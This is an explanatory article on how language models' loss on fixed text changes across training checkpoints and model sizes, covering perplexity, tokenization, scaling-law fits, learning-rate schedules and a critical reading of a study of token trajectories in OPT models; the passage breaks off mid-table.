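# How a language model's likelihood on fixed text changes across training checkpoints and model sizes

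## Measuring a model's loss on fixed text during training

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. Developers train it on a large body of writing by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make that writing more probable under the model. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers usually save copies of the weights along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that can score a text. The scores that successive checkpoints give the same text form the model's trajectory on that text. By comparing trajectories from models of several sizes, researchers can study whether small and large models learn the same things in the same order, and when they begin to differ.

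Scoring the text requires little more than logarithms. The difficulties come from choices about which text to use, how the model splits text into tokens, what to plot on the horizontal axis, and how far a run had progressed through its planned schedule when the developers saved the checkpoint. Some of these choices can change which of two models looks better.

### From probabilities to loss and perplexity

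A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to assign every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To score an existing text, one looks up the probability assigned to the actual next token at each position. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text.

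Such products shrink fast (a hundred tokens at 0.1 each give 10⁻¹⁰⁰), so researchers take the negative logarithm of each probability and add instead of multiplying. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is called its surprisal, usually measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. The loss is the average surprisal over all tokens in the text, normally computed with natural logarithms and measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is called the loss because it is the same quantity that training reduces. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

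If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their negative natural logarithms are 0.693 and 3.912. The loss is the mean of these, 2.303, and the perplexity is 10, the same as for a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten candidates at each position. The second token accounts for 85% of the total. If a later checkpoint raises the 0.02 to 0.04, the loss drops by 0.35. If it instead raises the 0.5 to 0.52, an equal gain in probability, the loss drops by only 0.02. The change in loss depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so much of the loss's movement during training can come from tokens that remain improbable throughout.

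### Choosing the text and keeping it out of training

Tracking a model's loss during training requires scoring every checkpoint on the same text. The model should not have been trained on that text, because it can memorize passages from its training data, and a falling loss would then reflect that memorization. Kaplan and colleagues reserved about 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens of web text for testing, and also tested on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl.

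Text held out from a corpus can still appear in the training data, because much of the text on the web is duplicated. For *Paloma*, a benchmark for measuring loss across many kinds of text, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) removed every training document that shared a paragraph with the test data. They ignored very short paragraphs, which could match by chance, and left code alone, since lines of code are short and recur everywhere. Exact matching also misses lightly edited copies. Researchers who study other people's checkpoints can't clean the training data at all. For example, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, tracked one open model's loss during training by scoring it on C4, a filtered web crawl that many developers also train on.

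A test set must be large enough to keep sampling noise low. Magnusson and colleagues chose roughly 100,000 tokens per kind of text and a million per source. Sampling noise affects comparisons between checkpoints somewhat less than these figures suggest, because all checkpoints score the same passages and any oddities in the sample are common to them all.

A bigger problem is that the average hides differences between domains. Paloma divides text from 16 sources into 546 domains, such as a single forum, a programming language or an academic field. Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models, each on a different corpus, and kept everything else the same. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from arXiv in one source. On an overlapping collection of academic papers in another source, a model can have a perplexity of 14. The subject matter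 is similar, but the arXiv files are full of typesetting code, which C4's filters remove. The three models trained only on web crawl got worse on some domains for part of their training, but this wasn't visible in their aggregate perplexity.

The result also depends on how the losses are averaged. Ordinary perplexity pools all tokens, so each domain counts in proportion to the number of tokens sampled from it. Magnusson and colleagues also averaged the perplexities of the domains, giving each domain equal weight, but one extreme domain can then dominate the average. Common strings can also dominate the loss. In a test with one of the Pythia models (an open family described below), 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss because those strings occurred so often, even though they were individually easy to predict.

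### Why tokenizers make perplexities incomparable

Loss is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently, so two models can assign a text the same probability but have different losses on it. Suppose both assign a 40-character English sentence a total probability of e⁻²⁰. If one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 8, their losses are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2.

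The usual remedy is to divide by a measure of the text's length that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Bits per byte is the total surprisal in bits divided by the number of bytes in the file. Plain English takes one byte per character, so both models in the example score 28.9/40, or 0.72. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses this unit to compare DeepMind's model Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) with its older Gopher (280 billion), which had a different tokenizer. Chinchilla scored lower, hence better, on every part of the Pile, a large public text collection. Its scores ranged from 0.34 on code from GitHub to 1.11 on a set of mathematics problems, so a single average would again hide large differences between kinds of text.

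Magnusson and colleagues regard bits per byte as a partial fix and prefer to give all models the same vocabulary, because the vocabulary determines which sequences a model can assign probability to. The problem doesn't arise within a family of models that share a tokenizer, and most trajectory studies compare models only within a family. Comparing single tokens across families is still a problem, because a token in one vocabulary may not exist in another.

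### Four horizontal axes

Researchers use four criteria to decide when checkpoints from different models count as being at the same point in training.

Training steps are the crudest measure of training progress. A step is one update of the weights, so how much text a model has read also depends on the batch size, the amount of text used for each update. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) points out that models of different sizes in the OPT family, the subject of the next section, had different batch sizes. They had therefore read different amounts of text by, for example, step 10,000.

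Comparing models at equal numbers of training tokens holds the amount of text constant. If the developers also kept the order of the data the same, the models have trained on exactly the same text, and a difference between them comes from size, the learning settings or chance. The larger model still uses more compute, since a model ten times as large does about ten times the arithmetic on every token.

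The third axis is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND FLOPs. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4N more. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this approximation against a full count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found it accurate to within about 10%. At equal compute, a small model has been trained on more text than a large one. Comparing models at equal compute is useful for deciding how to spend a fixed training budget.

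Finally, one can match checkpoints by their overall loss on a broad validation set instead of by training time. An equal-loss comparison shows whether two models that predict equally well on average also predict particular tokens equally well. The result can depend on the choice of validation text, and the method works only where the models' ranges of loss overlap. A large model late in training may have a lower loss than a small one will ever reach.

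### A formula for loss, and a crossover

How far apart these axes can lie is easiest to see with numbers. Kaplan and colleagues had found that test loss falls as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, over several orders of magnitude. They noted that the fitted constants depend on vocabulary and tokenization and so have no fundamental meaning. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted the final losses with

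L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β the penalty for having trained on only D tokens. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (Why power laws should fit at all comes up later, with the work on abrupt token learning.)

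The table compares models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters at the same compute, with D calculated from C ≈ 6ND. The last column uses corrected constants, explained below.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 125 million | 13.3 billion | 3.01 | 2.97 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 3.17 | 3.11 |
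| 10²¹ | 125 million | 1.33 trillion | 2.57 | 2.63 |
| 10²¹ | 1.3 billion | 128 billion | 2.33 | 2.32 |

With the smaller budget, the small model has the lower loss because the large one has trained on very few tokens. With a hundred times as much compute, the order reverses. Under the 2022 constants, the small model's size penalty is 0.72, so its loss cannot fall below 2.41 however long it trains, and the large model's loss is already below that at 10²¹ FLOPs. The two curves cross at about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, where both losses are near 2.83.

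When loss is plotted against tokens, the curves for the same two models never cross. At equal D the data penalty is identical for both, so the large model's loss is 0.39 lower throughout. If the models are instead compared at equal loss, the small model after 1.33 trillion tokens (loss 2.57) is matched with the large model after only 17 billion. Whether the small model is ahead early in training therefore depends on how "early" is defined.

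The 2022 constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the graphics file of a published figure and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Part of the discrepancy came from rounding the original β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes a visible difference when D is in the hundreds of billions. The rest arose because the fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them and so stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The refitted formula implies that a model should ideally train on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the 2022 constants imply about 70. The lower figure matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla and the results of their two other methods of estimation.

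After the correction, the crossover still occurs, but at a lower compute of roughly 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Its location is less certain than its existence, and the second decimal is unreliable. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and two of the four rows in the table fall outside that range, one below and one above. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that this type of formula forecast larger runs from smaller ones less accurately as the gap in compute widened.

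### Why an unfinished run looks worse than it is

Every loss in the table comes from a finished run, which its developers planned from the start for exactly that many tokens. A checkpoint from the middle of a longer run differs from a finished model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

Developers usually start with a high learning rate and lower it during training. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) compares the weights to something moving along a valley with steep walls. A high rate moves them quickly down the valley but keeps them swinging from wall to wall. Lowering the rate reduces the swing, and they settle near the floor. A checkpoint from the high-rate phase may be far down the valley, but its measured loss includes its height above the valley floor.

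The most common schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve from its peak to about a tenth of it. The rate falls slowly at first and is still about 98% of its peak a tenth of the way through the run, then 55% at the halfway mark. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss was best when the schedule was about as long as the run, and that a schedule more than 25% too long made the loss clearly worse. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports the same result for smaller models. At any given number of steps, the run planned to end there had the lowest perplexity.

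In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) model the loss at a given step as a power law in the sum of all learning rates so far, minus a term for the reduction in loss from learning rate decay. That term is roughly proportional to how far the learning rate has fallen from its peak, so a mid-run checkpoint shows only part of the reduction. They warn against applying a formula fitted on final losses to intermediate steps.

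This error distorts comparisons at equal compute because it differs between model sizes. Suppose developers train both models from the table on 300 billion tokens with a cosine schedule. The small model finishes after 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. With the same compute, the large model has been trained on 29 billion tokens, less than a tenth of its run, and its learning rate has hardly changed. If both models had completed their schedules at these token counts, the 2022 formula would predict a loss 0.16 lower for the large model. The checkpoints will show a smaller lead because only the small model's learning rate has decayed. In any family that trains all sizes on the same number of tokens, the larger model is at an earlier stage of its schedule when compute is equal.

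Losses taken from the middle of training runs seem to have misled researchers once already. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into model size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attribute part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of mid-run losses from runs that all had the same learning-rate schedule, set for about 130 billion tokens. They think another part came from most of the earlier models being very small. Kaplan and colleagues had reported that the choice of schedule made little difference at convergence, which may well be right, but that result does not cover checkpoints far from convergence.

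Comparisons between checkpoints can account for learning-rate decay in three ways. Magnusson and colleagues advise matching checkpoints by the share of the run completed. If all models in a family have the same token budget, this means comparing them at equal token counts, where the learning rate is at the same stage of decay for every size, but compute is no longer equal. A second option is to train with a constant rate and branch off a short cooldown from each chosen checkpoint, during which the rate drops to zero. In the 2024 experiments, such a run matched a cosine run of the same length, and a cooldown of 10,000 steps was enough in a run of 200,000. This requires further training, which not everyone who downloads a checkpoint has the compute to do. The option that needs the least compute is to average the weights over a stretch of training. With a constant rate, averaging closed only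 part of the gap to a cooldown, but on a cosine run the averaged checkpoints came close to the results of shorter, finished runs.

The learning-rate schedule can also affect comparisons at equal loss. The small model at the end of its run and the large one at 17 billion tokens may share a loss of 2.57, but the small model's learning rate has decayed, while the large model's is still high enough to keep its weights fluctuating. If their predictions on particular tokens differ, size may not be the only reason. The schedule can also affect measurements within a single run. In runs with a cooldown, the loss drops sharply as soon as the learning rate starts to fall, and some developers change the mix of training text at the same time. If a token's probability jumps at that point, either change could be the cause.

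### Public checkpoints

Training a family of models in order to study their trajectories is expensive, so most of this research uses checkpoints that developers have released. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, whose own subject was the order in which models acquire skills, worked with four such families:

- Pythia, the oldest of them, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The family also has smaller members.
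- OLMo 2, with 1, 7 and 13 billion.
- OLMo 3, a newer generation, with 7 billion.
- LLM360's Amber and Crystal, both with 7 billion, one trained mainly on natural language and the other with an emphasis on code.

Liu and colleagues left out the smaller Pythia models because those models did too poorly on the tasks. Likelihood is still informative for models this weak. A model that answers every question wrongly still assigns a probability to the right answer, and that probability can rise for a long time before accuracy does. This is a major reason to measure loss.

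From each run they sampled about 20 checkpoints within the first trillion tokens, at intervals of roughly 20 billion. This spacing was chosen for their purposes and would be too coarse for others. By the 2022 formula, the data penalty falls by about 0.25 between 5 and 20 billion tokens, and by only 0.29 between 20 and 300 billion. Evenly spaced checkpoints therefore give little detail on the early period, when loss changes fastest, and they miss any rise that reverses before the next checkpoint.

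The six models that Magnusson and colleagues trained for Paloma complement these families because they differ in training corpus but not in size. Xia and colleagues obtained their OPT checkpoints from the developers.

All of these models have open weights, and none of the trajectory studies named so far used checkpoints from a closed frontier model. DeepMind said in 2022 that it would not release Chinchilla, which it had trained to test predictions from more than 400 smaller scaling runs. Outsiders can read the loss curves DeepMind published for the scaling runs, but they cannot measure the loss on a new text at any point in those runs.

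## How single tokens changed in OPT models of six sizes

The overall loss on a text can fall steadily while a model gets worse at predicting some of its words. Xia and colleagues followed about 100,000 individual tokens through the training of six sizes of Meta AI's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They found that once models of different sizes reach the same overall loss, groups of tokens have mostly changed in similar ways. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that language models learn the same phenomena in the same order whatever their size. Their paper, presented at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, also covers generated text and the BIG-Bench collection of test questions.

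### The OPT models and their checkpoints

Meta AI built OPT to give outside researchers a model close to GPT-3, which they could use only through OpenAI's paid service. The training corpus contained about 180 billion tokens from news, books, Wikipedia, web pages, subtitles, patents and Reddit threads (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Models of every size trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 passes through the corpus. They all use the same tokenizer, so the likelihood of a single token can be compared across sizes.

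Xia and colleagues used 18 to 36 checkpoints per model. The last column of the table gives the batch size times the step number for the first and last checkpoints.

| Parameters | Tokens per step | Planned steps | Checkpoints | Range covered (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.5 million | 600,000 | 36 | 1 to 280 billion |
| 1.3 billion | 1 million | 300,000 | 22 | 2 to 260 billion |
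| 6.7 billion | 2 million | 150,000 | 21 | 4 to 280 billion |
| 13 billion | 4 million | 75,000 | 18 | 8 to 280 billion |
| 30 billion | 4 million | 75,000 | 18 | 8 to 280 billion |
| 175 billion | 2 million | 150,000 | 32 | 8 to 280 billion |

The trajectories therefore stop a little before the end of training, and for the three largest models they start only after 8 billion tokens, when much of the fastest learning is over. A few checkpoints were missing or corrupted. The Pythia family (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), released shortly afterwards, is better suited to this kind of work because it has 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, all trained on the same data in the same order.

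### Sorting tokens by their trend

Xia and colleagues took the first 2,048 tokens of each of 50 held-out texts from PG-19, a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg. The first token of each text has no context to predict it from, which leaves 50 × 2,047 = 102,350 predictions. Two occurrences of "the" count as two tokens. OPT's training corpus included other books from Project Gutenberg, so the models had been trained on similar writing. Xia and colleagues report similar patterns on Wikipedia and subtitles, but they show results only for books.

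To classify a token, they picked a starting checkpoint j, for instance the one 10% of the way through training, and took the token's perplexity there and at every later checkpoint. They divided each value by the one at j and fitted a straight line:

PPL_i / PPL_j = α + β(i − j)

Here i is the checkpoint's position in the list and β is the slope. A p-value for the slope gives the probability of a line at least this steep if there were no trend and the deviations from the line were independent. The three categories are:

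- **Upward**, if β is positive and its p-value is below 0.05. Xia and colleagues also call this "forgetting".
- **Downward**, if β is negative and its p-value is below 0.05 ("still learning").
- **Stagnated**, if the token has neither trend and its perplexities at the start and the end both lie within 5% of the geometric mean of the series ("already learned").

For a token with an average perplexity of 5 (a probability of 0.2), the 5% band runs from 4.75 to 5.25, or from a probability of about 0.21 down to 0.19. This is about 0.05 nats of loss on either side. Because the band is relative, a token with a probability of 0.0001 can count as stagnated as easily as one with a probability of 0.9.

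The trend categories have no such threshold for the size of the change. Dividing each value by the first changes the steepness of the slope but not its sign or p-value. A token whose probability rises from 0.990 to 0.995 with little noise therefore counts as "still learning", while a token that loses a third of its probability erratically may fit no category.

About 60% of tokens met one of the three definitions. The other 40% include many with large swings, and probably also tokens whose perplexity rose a good deal and came back down, because a straight line fitted to a rise and fall has little slope. In Xia and colleagues' separate plot of the unclassified tokens, perplexity after the 10% mark rose and fell slightly in the three smallest models and stayed flat or fell in the others.

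Using the checkpoint's position in the list as the horizontal axis is also a problem because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the three checkpoints after the 10% mark come within the next 10,000 steps, and the rest are 20,000 steps apart. Three of the fourteen intervals in the regression therefore cover about 4% of the remaining steps. Xia and colleagues say the spacing should not affect the analysis. That is reasonable for a token whose likelihood moves in one direction throughout, but less so for one whose likelihood reverses direction early.

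When the starting point was later, the share of stagnated tokens was larger and the shares of upward and downward tokens were smaller. The paper's interpretation is that more tokens had been learned by then. But part of the change would occur even if no more tokens had been learned. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the regression has 15 checkpoints from the 10% mark but only 8 from the 40% mark, so a slope of the same size is less likely to be statistically significant. The learning rate also fell linearly to a tenth of its peak over the run, which makes the predictions for all tokens change less towards the end, including tokens the model still predicts badly.

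### The same tokens in other models

Xia and colleagues chose a set of tokens by its trend in one model and plotted the perplexity of the same set in all six, because sorting tokens within one model reveals little about the effect of model size.

Tokens that stagnated after the first 10% of training in the 1.3-billion-parameter model were also flat in the larger models. But tokens that had stagnated in the 175-billion-parameter model were still improving in smaller ones. Stagnated tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners, punctuation and the later pieces of words that the tokenizer had split. In one sample passage, the tokenizer splits "propeller" into "prope" and "ller", and the second piece is easy to predict from the first.

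Xia and colleagues infer that the stagnated tokens of a large model roughly include those of a small one. This is plausible, but "10% of training" is a very different stage for the two. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the 175-billion model had used about 3.2 × 10²² FLOPs by then, some 13 times as much as the 1.3-billion model used in its whole run. It would be surprising if the small model had not still been catching up. The inference also goes from the perplexity of a set to its members, and a set can stay flat while some of its tokens improve and others get worse. A count of how many tokens stagnated in both models would settle this, but they do not give one. (*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, a later paper, comes with the loss curves of a million tokens, so others can do such counts themselves: *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) is discussed further on.)

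Every model had some tokens whose perplexity rose during training. Xia and colleagues selected the tokens whose perplexity rose after the first 10% of training in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. In larger models, the perplexity of these tokens first rose and then fell. For tokens selected the same way in the 6.7-billion model, perplexity also rose in the larger models, but it fell again only in the 175-billion model. The pattern was similar but much milder when they selected tokens whose perplexity rose after the first 40% of training.

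Tokens whose perplexity rose in the 175-billion-parameter model mostly improved in smaller ones. In the 13- and 30-billion models, their perplexity began to rise only at the end of training. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that particular amounts of compute set off particular kinds of learning in models of any size. The amounts of compute are at least of the same order of magnitude. The paper gives the starting point for this set of tokens in the 175-billion model as 10% of training in one place and 20% in another, or about 3.2 and 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs. By their last checkpoints, the 13- and 30-billion models had used about 2.2 and 5.0 × 10²² FLOPs.

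Plotting the curves against validation perplexity instead of compute compares the models at equal loss. This perplexity is measured on the whole OPT validation set, which covers books, news, subtitles and other text. For stagnated, upward and downward tokens alike, the curves of the different sizes then largely overlapped. The exception was on tokens whose perplexity had risen in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. That model kept getting worse on them as its overall perplexity improved, while the larger models all followed the same rise and fall in perplexity.

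Models with the same overall loss can have different losses on each group of tokens, so this overlap was not guaranteed. For example, if half the tokens in a text are function words and half are content words, a model with losses of 1.0 and 4.0 on the two halves has the same overall loss, 2.5, as one with losses of 1.3 and 3.7. On these books, large and small models with the same overall loss seem to have had similar losses on each of these groups, though large models could have, for instance, learned facts sooner and grammar later.

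### The effect of choosing tokens by their trend

When tokens are chosen because they rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, their rise there is guaranteed, so only the other models' curves are evidence of anything. Even for those curves, it helps to work out what one would expect.

Suppose that the change in a token's log perplexity after the starting point is s + r. The part s is common to all OPT models, for example because the token is hard in a particular way. The part r is peculiar to one training run and depends on things like the random initial weights. Choosing tokens with a large s + r picks out high values of both. In another model r takes new values that average zero, so only s carries over. If both parts are normally distributed around zero, the other models will on average show a fraction

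Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(r))

of the rise in the model used for the selection. With equal variances this is a half. With no common part it is zero, and since most tokens improve during training, the other models' curves would then simply fall.

The larger models' curves did rise at first, so the rise has a common part. Selection could also explain why only the 1.3-billion-parameter model's curve failed to overlap with the others. The tokens were chosen by their rise in that model, so its curve contains its own r, which pushes it up, while the other curves don't contain that r. The additional plots fit this explanation. When Xia and colleagues chose tokens by their rise in the 6.7-, 13- or 30-billion-parameter model instead, the other models again followed a similar trend. If the odd curve is always that of the model used for selection, it is not a property of models with 1.3 billion parameters.

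But the exception could reflect a real effect of model size, because a smaller model may be unable to recover on tokens that a larger one eventually gets right. Training a second 1.3-billion-parameter model from different initial weights would help to distinguish this effect from selection. If the same tokens rose just as much in the second model, selection would not be the explanation.

Selection also affects when perplexity appears to turn upward. Xia and colleagues note that the upward tokens' perplexity first fell and then rose. Some of that fall is real, since nearly all tokens improve at the very beginning of training. However, selecting tokens whose perplexity rises from the 10% mark favours those that happened to have unusually low perplexity at that checkpoint, which adds a dip exactly where the measurement starts.

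For these reasons, the late rise in the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models is the study's best evidence for a common order. Xia and colleagues didn't use either model to choose those tokens, yet both began to get worse on them at roughly the same stage as the 175-billion-parameter model. But the rise appears only at the very end of the two runs, and the checkpoints are 16 billion tokens apart.

### Flat can mean learned, unlearned or unlearnable

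Whether the models learn the "same things in the same order" also depends on what the flat tokens are. These tokens are labeled "already learned", but the test requires only that their perplexity stay steady, whether it is high or low. A character's surname, the first time it appears in a novel, may stay at a probability of one in ten thousand throughout training and still get the label.

*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) separated these cases in a different setting. The researchers continued training TinyLlama, a finished model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens after every billion training tokens. Loss stayed low on 51% of the held-out tokens, stayed high on 11%, fell on 26% and rose on 12%. The model therefore predicted between a sixth and a fifth of the tokens that did not change much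 badly throughout. Lin and colleagues think that many of these are inherently unpredictable, in which case no amount of training would help.

We can't apply those proportions to OPT. TinyLlama had already finished its main training, so it had learned most of the easy tokens before the first measurement, and the text was of a different kind. Xia and colleagues did find function words and punctuation among the stagnated tokens, which suggests that the models had learned many of those tokens well. But when a token's likelihood stays flat in two models, they may have both learned it or both failed to, and only the first case is evidence that they learned the same thing.

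Xia and colleagues report average curves for sets of tokens, each chosen by its trend after a single starting point. They did not estimate when each token was learned, or rank tokens within a model and compare the rankings across sizes. Two models could learn the tokens within one of these sets in opposite orders and still produce the same average curve.

### One run of each size

Meta AI trained each size once. Two models of the same size with different initial weights would also differ somewhat on individual tokens. Without knowing by how much, it is hard to say whether a difference between the models with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters is large, or whether curves that "largely overlap" are as close as those from two runs of one model. A study with five runs, described later, provides this kind of comparison, but only for one small model.

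Having only a single run matters most at 175 billion parameters, where hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over about two months. The loss also diverged several times, rising sharply without recovering, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. Zhang and colleagues report that these learning-rate changes clearly affected validation perplexity. This was the only run in which the rise on tokens from the 6.7-billion model was followed by a fall. The fall may occur only in very large models, but a change in the learning rate could also have caused it.

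The p-values are also less reliable than they look, because the standard formula assumes that a token's deviations from the trend line are independent across checkpoints. Each checkpoint continues training from the previous one's weights, so a token whose perplexity is above the line at one checkpoint will probably be above it at the next. This makes the p-values too small, and a token that merely drifts can seem to have a definite trend. Even if the deviations were independent and no token had a trend, the 0.05 threshold would classify 2.5% of tokens as trending upward and another 2.5% as trending downward, or about 2,560 of the 102,350 in each direction. With drifting perplexities, the number could be much higher. A smaller slope is also enough for significance in models with more checkpoints, so category sizes are not strictly comparable between the 175-billion and 13-billion models.

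None of this would make different models agree with one another, so the finding that they overlap at equal perplexity still stands. It mainly affects how many tokens, and which ones, fall into the upward and downward categories. Xia and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with the same data and similar training procedures. All the OPT models were trained on the same corpus, so comparing them can't show whether the order of learning comes from that corpus or from language models in general.

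### Why "double descent" is only an analogy

Xia and colleagues call the rise and fall in the larger models "double descent". The term comes from research on overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers and other networks, often with some training labels deliberately made wrong. As they increased a network's size or training time, its error on test images fell, rose, and fell again. The error peaked roughly where the network could only just fit all its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at this point there is essentially one way to fit the data, so forcing the network to fit the wrong labels too makes its predictions on other data worse. A larger network has many ways to fit the data and can memorize the wrong labels with less damage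 to its other predictions.

The OPT models differ from this. Their loss on the whole validation set kept falling, and the rise appears only in tokens that the researchers had selected because the loss on them rose in another model. The models were also far from fitting their training data perfectly, and had been trained on most of it once or twice. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models first overfit to these tokens and later generalize better. They did not compare the loss on training text with the loss on similar held-out text, which would be necessary to test this.

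They also describe themselves as the first to observe double descent during language model training. That can only be true of selected tokens in ordinary training. Some months earlier, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) had reported double descent in the test loss on all tokens, for language models with 800 million parameters. Producing it required filling 90% of the training data with text repeated between 100 and 10,000 times. At 50%, the loss had a long plateau instead of a peak. The peaks and plateaus came when the models had nearly memorized the repeated text, which is much closer to the original meaning of double descent.

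Repeated data is unlikely to have caused the rise in OPT. At the 10% mark, the models had been trained on 30 billion tokens from a corpus of 180 billion, so if training went through the corpus in order, a rise that began at that point started long before the second pass. Zhang and colleagues had also removed near-identical documents. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that repeating data just twice could harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they expected less damage in longer runs.

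Another account of double descent may be easier to apply to single tokens. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) attributes double descent over training time to a sum of several parts of the error, each of which falls and then rises. Because the parts reach their lowest points at different times, the total can fall, rise and fall again. This can happen in small models as well as large ones, but nobody has shown that it happens in OPT.

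A token's perplexity may rise during training because the model has learned to expect a different token, without any overfitting. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so raising the probability of one continuation leaves less for the others. A model that learns that "United" usually precedes "States" would for a time give "Nations" a lower probability, even in texts about diplomacy. In those texts, the perplexity of "Nations" would rise, then fall once the model makes better use of earlier sentences. A model too small to use that wider context would show only the rise. This is a guess, but one could test it by checking which tokens gain probability when the correct one loses it.

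Xia and colleagues looked for what the rising tokens have in common, but found no clear difference from the whole validation set in parts of speech or positions in the text. Because the pattern appears at every model size, they conclude that the tokens must share some still unknown property of language. The agreement between models does suggest something systematic, but some of the tokens will have risen by chance in the one run used to choose them, and these would make any common property harder to see. Xia and colleagues say they cannot explain the pattern and do not know whether it comes from the data, the training objective or the optimization.

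## Text that small models find more likely than large ones

In the OPT family, larger models assign higher probability to almost any text written by people. But the probabilities a model assigns to all possible token sequences of a given length add up to 1, so if a model with 30 billion parameters assigns more probability to human writing than one with 125 million, it must assign less to something else. Xia and colleagues looked for such text. They failed with two kinds of text they designed by hand, then succeeded by having the two models generate text together. This produced mostly fluent but odd prose that became less likely as models got larger. However, they constructed this prose from differences between the two models' predictions. In ordinary text, the cases others have found where larger models assign lower probability mostly involve single words and formatting.

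### Random tokens and wrong answers

Xia and colleagues first tried corrupting subtitles from OPT's validation set, cut to at most 100 tokens. They replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the tokens with random ones, expecting larger models to assign lower probability to the noisy text. Perplexity still generally fell as model size increased, even when every token was replaced. Deleting, inserting or repeating tokens gave similar results.

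They explain this by a model's ability to find patterns earlier in a text and continue them, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Larger models do this better, so they adapt faster to whatever the context contains, including noise. The perplexities that Xia and colleagues report support this explanation. If every one of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries had been equally likely at each position, no model could have averaged a perplexity below 50,000. The reported values are much lower, so some tokens presumably came up more often than others. A model that picks up those frequencies from the context and learns to ignore the order can then do better than one that keeps predicting ordinary sentences.

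The second attempt used wrong answers to 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. These became more likely with model size too, as did the right answers. In one task, every option is a date in the same format, so a model that has learned the format will raise the probability of all of them. Suppose a larger model raises the right answer from 0.10 to 0.40 and a wrong one from 0.05 to 0.10. The wrong answer is now twice as likely, but its share of their combined probability has dropped from a third to a fifth.

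Neither kind of text was a good place to look for sequences that are more likely under the small model. The larger model's extra probability must come from sequences that are already likely under the small model, which are roughly those the small model would generate itself. Random tokens have almost no probability under either model.

### Subtracting one model from another

The method that worked generates text one token at a time. At each position, Xia and colleagues combined the two models' probabilities for each possible next token as

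p′ = λ₁ · p_small + λ₂ · p_large

where each λ lies between −1 and 1. They then set negative values to zero and divided the rest by their sum, so that the result was again a probability distribution. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = −1, the large model's probabilities are subtracted from the small model's, and only tokens that the small model finds more likely remain.

Here is one step with a vocabulary of three words and invented numbers. The text so far is "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that".

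| Next word | 125M model | 30B model | Difference | After renormalizing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.600 | 0.879 | −0.279 | 0 | 0.68 |
| great | 0.390 | 0.120 | +0.270 | 0.968 | 3.25 |
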